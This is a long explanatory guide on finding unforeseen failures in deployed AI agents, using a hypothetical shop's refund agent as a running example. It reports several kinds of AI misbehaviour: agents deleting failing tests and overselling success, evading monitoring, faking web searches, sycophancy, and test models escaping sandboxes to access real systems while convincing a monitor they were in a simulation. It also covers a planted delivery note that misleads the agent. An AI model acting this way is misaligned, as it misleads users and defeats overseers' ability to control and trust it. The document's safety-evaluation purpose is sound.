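In 2024, Anthropic described a way around this problem, a system called Clio. The shop could copy its four steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
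3. A language model reads examples from each group and gives the group a name.
4. People look through the names and inspect the groups they did not expect.

Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing real use, groups conversations without anyone deciding in advance what the groups will be. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, so reviewing them one at a time would have flagged none of them.

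Suppose the shop sorts a month's 6,000 conversations into 80 groups, and the team recognises 79 of them. The last group shows a failure that no row in the scenario set covers. In its 35 conversations, a customer asks for a gift receipt. The shop has no such document, so the agent emails the ordinary order confirmation, with the price on it, to the person receiving the gift.

The search can find only what the summaries preserve. "The customer asked for a refund and the agent issued it" is an accurate summary of a late refund, and the software would group it with hundreds of correct refunds. Grouping is therefore better at revealing unexpected requests than unexpected mistakes. The shop could improve the grouping by adding facts from its own software to each summary, such as the amount paid and the days since delivery. Clio also hides very small groups to protect privacy, because a rare conversation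 might identify someone. This can hide new failures too, since they are usually rare at first.

Other researchers search for behaviours instead of topics. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for two behaviours, overselling success and evading monitoring. Severe cases of each appeared in about 2% of sessions. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user it had converted all the tests. Sorting sessions by topic would probably have put that one under "updating tests". But Zhang chose both behaviours beforehand, so the figures show how common two known failures are in real use.

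### Replaying old conversations with a new model

By the time a failure appears in the records, customers have already met it. Deployment simulation lets a developer look earlier. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
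2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the models that grade the replies, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, use the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

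A customer might have told the shop's old model, "It came broken and my daughter's birthday is tomorrow." The new model has to answer the same message, and no test writer had to invent the birthday. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the third step adds rows to the table of scenarios, and the fourth estimates a probability for each row. The fifth step is unusual in safety testing because it shows the developer how wrong the test was.

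Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as harassment, and 9 categories of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools.

### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation was first compared with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used. These tests consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and cover nine of the 20 categories. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the study, so there were three releases to forecast, with nine changes each, or 27 changes. In 13 of those, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

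Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed the extremist content test, so it predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without those three cases, replaying ordinary conversations would score nine out of ten and the older tests seven out of ten. That gap is much smaller, but a test that every model passes is a real weakness, and replaying ordinary conversations avoids it.

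It was harder to beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast scored better than GPT-5.2's real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis failed. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A few categories show how far apart the successes and failures were:

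| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. It also predicted that made-up facts would halve, but they became more common. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

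The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but the researchers did not make all of them before the release. They registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a revised set the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found and corrected a mistake in their estimates from Challenging Prompts. The simulation still did better than those estimates in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

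### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI's staff called calculator hacking. A comment by Jayjader on a Lemmy forum quotes what appears to be an earlier OpenAI post. The post says that a training bug had accidentally rewarded superficial use of web tools, and that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in use.

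A premortem or a hazard analysis probably would not have produced this scenario, because someone would have had to imagine the bug or ask why a model would pretend to look up a sum. The failure was the only new type of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5's old conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit picked out calculator hacking. They conclude that the audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour before release. That claim is retrospective, since GPT-5.1 was already public and they already knew about the behaviour. They do not explain how OpenAI first noticed it. Before a release, an audit may return a long list of oddities, and someone has to recognise which of them matter. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch something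 rare. Williams and colleagues themselves call the result limited evidence.

Once the behaviour had a name and a grader, the researchers could forecast how often it would occur, but their forecast was far too low. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They also expected a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

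To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the users' messages were the same in both cases, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and if it had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that their software ran the model differently from how ChatGPT runs it, and say they have since fixed this. Such a difference would probably affect behaviour like a model's misuse of its browser.

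### Predicting that nothing new will appear

Williams and colleagues also preregistered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% (roughly one in 35,000) or more. They then audited about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release and found no new type.

The threshold comes from the sample size. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new type of behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour at exactly the threshold rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new types, which brings the total chance of missing one to 5%.

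All of this depends on the audit never missing something that occurs ten times, and the only evidence for that is that it detected calculator hacking retrospectively. A team can test its own audit by planting failures. The shop could invent ten conversations in which the agent tells a customer that the shop has closed down, add them to a month's records, and check whether the audit finds them.

### Does the model behave the same way in a test?

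Real conversations have another advantage, which is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the conversation and asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
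| The model reasons about who is overseeing or grading it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model seemed to recognize most of the traditional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or doing their homework.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines six models for such a change, using agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle partway through a long task. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, the paper compares results on a test called "respecting warnings" with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

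All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

They attribute this to the models often misunderstanding the purpose of the test. Infobae reports an overall success rate of 46.1%. The rate was 61.3% when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. The shop's agent could make the same error. If it finds "Do not refund, card reported stolen" in an order record and suspects a test of planted instructions, it may think that ignoring the note is correct.

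Those percentages alone could mean that the models guessed wrong more often on the harder tasks. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between test and use is less certain than this effect, because the test tasks only approximately matched real situations and only six models were tested.

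Other models may err in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts agents to cheat, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the line and 53% with it). The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

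*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal signs linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The assessment gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

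A team therefore can't correct a test score by adding or subtracting a standard amount. It has to compare tests with real use for its own system, one type of situation at a time. It can also make the tests more realistic. For example, Anthropic has begun to base some scenarios on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

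### What a replay leaves out

Rare disasters are the most serious gap. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The shop has only 6,000 conversations a month, so a one-in-200,000 failure would turn up about once every three years. If that failure is a customer using a heater that could catch fire, the shop can't wait for it to appear in the records.

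Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. The shop could read every conversation that mentions smoke or a hospital, plus 1% of the rest, counting each conversation in that 1% as 100. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* page describes a tool called LASER that partly automates the choice of what to examine, combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. Both approaches need a person or model to have some idea of what a risky conversation looks like, so part of the original problem remains.

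Old conversations also lack new kinds of use. If the shop starts letting its agent change delivery addresses, the old conversations will contain no successful requests to do so, and customers will ask differently once they know the agent can. Conversations from March are also a poor guide to those in December. Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more over the weeks one model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

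Their sample also left out much of what people do with these models. It contained only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. A shop that also excluded conversations with attachments would miss any mistakes its agent makes about photographs, such as a customer's picture of a broken cup.

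Each replay normally covers one reply. In the British shop owner's story, the customer spent an hour talking a chatbot into a fake discount. Replaying the last message would show whether a new model also gives in at that point, but the new model might have answered the first message differently and never reached it. Early experiments with longer replays did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates, so this limitation may matter less for common failures than for those caused by persistent customers.

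Tools cause more trouble. The shop can't let an unreleased model pay out real money, so a second model has to play the part of the refund tool and the order records. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart, once the simulator also had:

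- the original session
- the code as it stood at the time
- examples of past tool responses
- read-only access to live services

The shop would need to do the same with its order records. If the simulator reads today's records, a parcel that was in transit during the original chat will appear as delivered two months ago, and the agent will face a different question from the one the customer asked. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may notice such inconsistencies and conclude that the conversation is artificial.

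A team with no records of its own can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat is unlikely to contain many conversations about returning kettles, so before launching its agent, the shop would probably learn more by having it answer old emails to the returns desk.

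### Failures that look like correct answers

Searching real conversations finds a failure only if something in the conversation looks wrong. Complaints and low ratings depend on customers noticing the failure, and they may have no way to. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small on-device language model that Apple offers app developers with 110 questions based on false premises, such as a property of a thing that doesn't exist. The model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them.

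They then compared 858 correct and 2,161 wrong answers that the model had given with high confidence. They recorded 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and the model's stated confidence, and trained a classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones using only these features. It scored 0.55, barely better than guessing (0.5). The model is much smaller than one a shop would normally use for customer service, so its error rates don't carry over to the shop's agent, but the shop could use the same method on its agent's answers.

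Asking the same question several times worked much better. When Pandey and colleagues had the model decline to answer if its attempts disagreed, confidently invented answers fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. However, this method uses several times as much computing and leaves more customers without an answer.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same task finds mistakes that vary between attempts, but it can miss mistakes that recur every time. An agent that has misunderstood the refund policy may wrongly issue a refund on day 47 in all five attempts, and the matching results would make the refund look safer. The customer won't complain either, because they receive the money.

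An agent can also complete a task correctly but do harm along the way. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports results from ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks developed using more than ten million anonymised real interactions. In about 10% of attempts that generally produced the correct result, the agent broke at least one safety requirement. Someone who checked only whether the task was done would have counted those attempts as successes.

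Some failures show only in the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues count a claim as fabricated when the model presents it as true but its reasoning indicates otherwise. A grader that sees only the reply may have no evidence of this, and developers usually don't give outsiders the full reasoning. On the WildChat conversations, the average error for misaligned behaviours was 2.5-fold with access to the reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even full access would stop helping if future models reasoned less openly.

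However, the shop has evidence outside the conversations. Its payment records show the date and amount of every refund, regardless of what the agent wrote to the customer. Each month, the returns desk could compare 50 randomly chosen conversations with the order records, the policy and the emails that went out. It should include conversations that ended with "Thanks!", because a customer who was refunded €80 by mistake would probably thank the agent too.

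## How should the set be revised after an incident or near miss?

A customer orders a €104 casserole dish and types "Refund agreed if not here by Friday" into the delivery-note box at checkout. The dish arrives on Saturday. On Monday she asks the agent what it can do about the delay. The agent finds the note in her order record, mistakes it for a promise by staff, and requests a full refund. Because the amount is over €100, the request goes to a clerk, who knows that customers write the delivery notes and rejects the request.

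Nobody lost money, but the agent would have refunded a dish that cost €5 less without asking anyone. The team should revise its scenario set after this near miss just as it would after a loss, in six steps:

1. Check a dated copy of the set. Had the team listed this event, listed it but judged it unlikely, or never listed it?
2. Name the assumption that failed.
3. Restate the event at two or three levels of generality.
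4. Search old records for other cases.
5. Add scenarios, each with a test that the team can repeat.
6. Merge or retire scenarios that have gone stale.

### Working through the near miss

The set already has a row in which a customer says in the chat that a manager has approved her refund. To decide whether this row covers the delivery note, the team can ask whether the row's test or safeguard would have caught the near miss. The test puts a false claim in the chat, and the safeguard is an instruction to ignore such claims in customers' messages. Neither involves the order record, so the near miss was a surprise.

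If the team had listed the event but expected it only once in ten years, the team would need to correct that estimate and any others it had made the same way. If it had planned a safeguard that nobody built, it would need to find out why.

The assumption that failed was that everything in the order record came from the shop. "The agent misread the note" is also true, but it gives the team nowhere else to look. The assumption leads to every other field that an outsider can fill in. The team can now restate the event:

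| Level | Scenario | Can the team test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The agent takes a delivery note for a promise by staff | Yes, with one order |
| Middle | The agent takes text that an outsider wrote in a record for the shop's own decision | Yes, one field at a time |
| Broad | The agent trusts information more than it should | Not until someone says which information |

The first two go into the set. The third can serve as a heading when the team looks for new scenarios.

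Next, an engineer searches a year of delivery notes for words such as "refund" and "promised", and finds two orders where the agent paid refunds it shouldn't have. A clerk then reads all 240 refunds on orders with any delivery note and finds one more, which the search had missed because the customer wrote in Polish. The casserole dish was therefore the fourth case, and the shop lost money on the first three.

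This search works only if the records show which version of the agent handled each order. The shop should therefore store the versions of the model, its instructions, the tools and the refund policy with each conversation. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, recommends a similar record for companies that test AI systems. They would log the configuration behind every test run so that they could later tell customers whether a faulty configuration had affected them.

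The team also needs tests it can run again. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, argues that red-teaming is often a one-off unless someone turns its findings into reusable tests. He works for the maker of a tool that does this, but the same applies to lessons from incidents. The shop has five fields that outsiders can fill in, so testing each with three wordings in two languages takes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 tests. A test passes if the payment records contain no refund request, whatever the agent told the customer. The team should add a few orders with a real promise in the staff-notes field, because otherwise an agent that ignored every note would pass.

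Finally, the team decides which scenarios to retire, keep or merge. It retires a scenario about a former courier's status codes, and records the date, the reason and what would justify restoring it. It keeps the late refund scenario, even though the date check has worked for a year, because that test would show if someone removed the check. It can merge the new rows for delivery notes and gift messages if the same safeguard protects against both.

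### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because of a failure that its staff had already discussed. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

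OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations, mostly for harm by malicious users | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
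| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI's model scored well, but experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because trial users liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it, so the failure wasn't a surprise in the sense used here. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Another brainstorming session would have added nothing, because OpenAI lacked a test that could stop a release.

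The failed assumption was that a model is behaving well if users like it. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well in a short trial. The same assumption had affected training, where one change rewarded the model for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together may have weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

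OpenAI revised its process at more than one level. It began adding tests for sycophancy, the failure that had just happened, to its release checks. It also promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. And it recognised that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, a change in use that could make other scenarios out of date too.

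The company wrote this account itself within days of the event, and it calls its explanation of the training an early assessment. Outsiders can't easily check whether a tester's unease now stops a release. The shop could make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, because paying every late refund would raise the score.

### Test environments that were not sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs, which made up three incidents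 at three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

Both companies had assumed that their test environments were sealed, but they were wrong for different reasons. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. Checking the connection before each run would have revealed the problem. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, but the models exploited flaws that nobody knew about. Somebody has to try to break out of an environment to find flaws like that in advance.

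OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found similar activity in a cybersecurity test after an alert on 27 June, and the people on call advised that the run could continue. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

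OpenAI is now setting clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run.

Anthropic's first search of its records missed some relevant transcripts. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had used an AI agent for the search. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. Claude identified the four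 known incidents again and found no others as serious.

That is reassuring, though Claude might overlook the same things as the models it was checking. For example, Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

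Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment, because the models appeared to believe everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It regretted making such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. A team should therefore record its first explanation as provisional and add scenarios that would matter if that explanation were wrong.

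Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies before. It had never tested them in a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. So it had known about the behaviour but not about this condition of use. It has since added several tests to its standard checks before a release. One closely imitates the incidents. Another uses software, data and infrastructure tasks that a model cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. The share of runs in which each model misbehaved varied greatly between the two:

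| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the imitation | Tried to get out during other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anyone who saw only the second test would think Mythos 5.1 had no problem. The two columns measure different actions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they rank the models differently. Anthropic cautions that the rates in the imitation, like those from other AI audits, may not match those in real use.

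The companies also changed how they set up tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that the environment is sealed and that each task has a solution. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still applies if a mistake in the settings leaves the internet accessible.

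Checking that tasks have solutions could matter a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. The shop can apply this lesson without running cybersecurity tests. It should check what its agent does when a customer asks for something impossible, such as a refund to a closed bank account.

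### Too narrow and too broad

After the casserole dish incident, the shop could stop the agent from reading delivery notes, but that would prepare the team only for a repeat of the same incident. A customer could still write the same thing in a gift message.

Anthropic's tests show that a team may miss other failures if it revises its set to copy only the best-known incident. One of Anthropic's three new scenarios imitates parts of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. None of the Claude models Anthropic had released attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but several took harmful actions in the other two scenarios.

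The opposite error is to make a scenario so general that nobody can test it. The broad version of the casserole scenario would match almost any later accident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors, shows how broad matching increases the number of incidents counted as covered. It counted an incident as covered if a company had disclosed that type of risk, and notes that matching incidents to the actual text of the disclosures would have left fewer covered. A scenario belongs in the set only if someone can write a test for it and say in advance what would count as a failure.

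Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, encourages both errors. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and telling only some of them how it had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. In a related study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they tended to remember giving higher estimates than they actually had for events they believed had happened.

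Hindsight affects how people judge precautions. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), about a quarter of the people deciding in advance said that a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who learned that a flood had followed, more than half said that the city had been negligent not to take it. Staff at the shop may feel that anyone could have foreseen the problem with delivery notes. If so, they will probably spend too much on preventing that exact event, and may not count it as a surprise.

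Besides checking the dated copy of the set, the shop can show 20 order records, including the one for the casserole dish, to a clerk who hasn't heard what happened and ask her what the agent might get wrong. If she doesn't mention the note, it was not an obvious risk.

New safeguards can also look more effective than they are when they are tested on the incident that informed them. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But before making that comparison, it had already used the investigators' findings to improve how well its monitors spotted such behaviour in old records. A fairer test would use incidents that the people who built the monitor had not studied.

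### Learning from other people's incidents

A team that relies only on its own accidents will learn slowly, but it can also draw on public databases of accidents elsewhere. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, most of which come from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that covers hazards as well as incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.

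These databases can supply scenarios that nobody at the organisation would have thought of, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass to be recorded: someone has to recognise that AI caused the harm, a report has to reach someone who passes it on, the database has to pick it up, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The biases at each stage multiply. For example, if a dramatic failure has an 80% chance of passing each of the four filters and a dull one has a 20% chance, their chances of being recorded are 41% and 0.16%, a 256-fold difference.

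Incident databases are likely to include shocking chatbot messages and fatal car crashes, but not a mistaken €80 refund to a customer who says thank you. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that databases based on news reports tend to miss technical incidents and can take months to add the ones they find. Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. It also warns that one product can account for many entries, so 50 entries may cover fewer than 50 kinds of failure.

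Trends are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, and fewer as AI becomes routine. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, and that such data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often they occur. So a team shouldn't retire scenarios just because the OECD finds that their themes are getting a smaller share of media coverage.

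The shop should read entries for ideas and, for each one, ask whether its own agent could do the same. If so, the entry can go through the same six steps as the casserole dish, starting with whether the set already covers it. If not, the team should record why, as it does for any scenario it rejects.

### What the rules say

Two well-known documents tell organisations to keep looking for new risks. Both are voluntary, but following the European one helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

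The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, so it wouldn't apply to the shop. These companies commit to identifying the large-scale risks from each model through a structured process and to developing scenarios for each risk. In doing so, they have to consider what they learn from monitoring the model after release, and from serious incidents and near misses involving that model or similar ones. Under the Code, the companies decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

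Companies that sign the Code also agree to reassess their whole approach to safety at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. The Code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples of such a reason.

Any organisation, including the shop, can use the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Version 1.0 (January 2023) calls for people and procedures to regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks, based partly on how the system performs in use. Under the framework, organisations should draw on public incident reports and feedback from outside the team when they judge how likely and how serious a harm is. They should also have a procedure for responding to a "previously unknown risk", which is close to what this section calls a surprise.

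Neither document says how far a team should generalise from an incident. The shop could add one dated row about delivery notes and reasonably claim to have followed NIST's advice, even if the agent still treated whatever customers typed into the gift-message box as true.

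## How can the failures still missing be estimated?

The shop's set now has rows for delivery notes and gift messages, but nobody knows how many failures are still missing. The team can judge this by how often its searches have found the same failure more than once. That is a better guide than the team's own impression, because people tend to overestimate how complete their lists are.

### Failures seen only once

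Suppose staff grade 10,000 conversations and find 200 failures. They sort these by kind, and 25 of the kinds have happened exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is:

kinds seen once ÷ all failures seen = 25 ÷ 200 = 12.5%

To see why, pick one of the 200 failures at random and pretend that it hasn't happened yet. It would be new only if none of the other 199 matched it, which is true of 25 of the 200. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011).

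The chance per conversation is much lower, at 25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.25%. With 6,000 conversations a month, the shop should expect about 15 next month to contain a kind of failure that staff have not yet seen. Neither figure shows how many kinds are missing, since the 15 conversations could come from a few kinds or from thousands of very rare ones. In 1984, the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for a rough minimum number of missing kinds. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen twice. With 25 kinds seen once and ten seen twice, the minimum would be 25² ÷ 20 ≈ 31.

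These estimates are imprecise when a team has found few failures. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts Good-Turing's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n failures. With 200 failures, the typical error is up to 5.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 7% or 18%. A formal guarantee that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work is much weaker, with a margin of 36 points either way at 95% confidence, so the team could not rule out that almost half of its next failures will be new.

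The estimate also depends on how finely staff divide failures into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable movement sensors. They started with 14 activities, then also divided the data by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which gave 78 categories. With finer categories, a larger share of the data fell in categories with few examples. They calculated these shares directly from observed frequencies, so their experiments do not test whether Good-Turing is accurate.

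If the shop counts a late refund in Polish and one in English as different kinds of failure, its estimate will rise. If it files everything under "wrong refund", the estimate will drop to zero. Before anyone starts counting, the shop needs a rule for which failures are the same kind. A sensible rule is that two failures are the same kind if the same safeguard would prevent both.

Good-Turing also requires a random sample, which red-teamers do not provide. A tester who submits the late refund in 20 wordings adds 20 failures but no new kinds, which lowers the estimate. A tester who is paid only for new kinds will report each kind once, so the estimate will be 100% no matter how few kinds are left to find. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that automated red-teaming concentrates on prompts that succeed,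 so it finds severe failures but does not show how probable they are.

The shop can still use the estimate to decide where to search next, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* does. Suppose 5% of the red team's attempts found a kind of failure that nobody else found, compared with 0.5% of the auditor agent's. Each red-team attempt is then about ten times as likely to find a new kind. But if a tester makes two attempts an hour and the auditor makes 400, the auditor should initially find about two new kinds an hour and the tester one every ten hours.

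### Checking the estimate after every conversation

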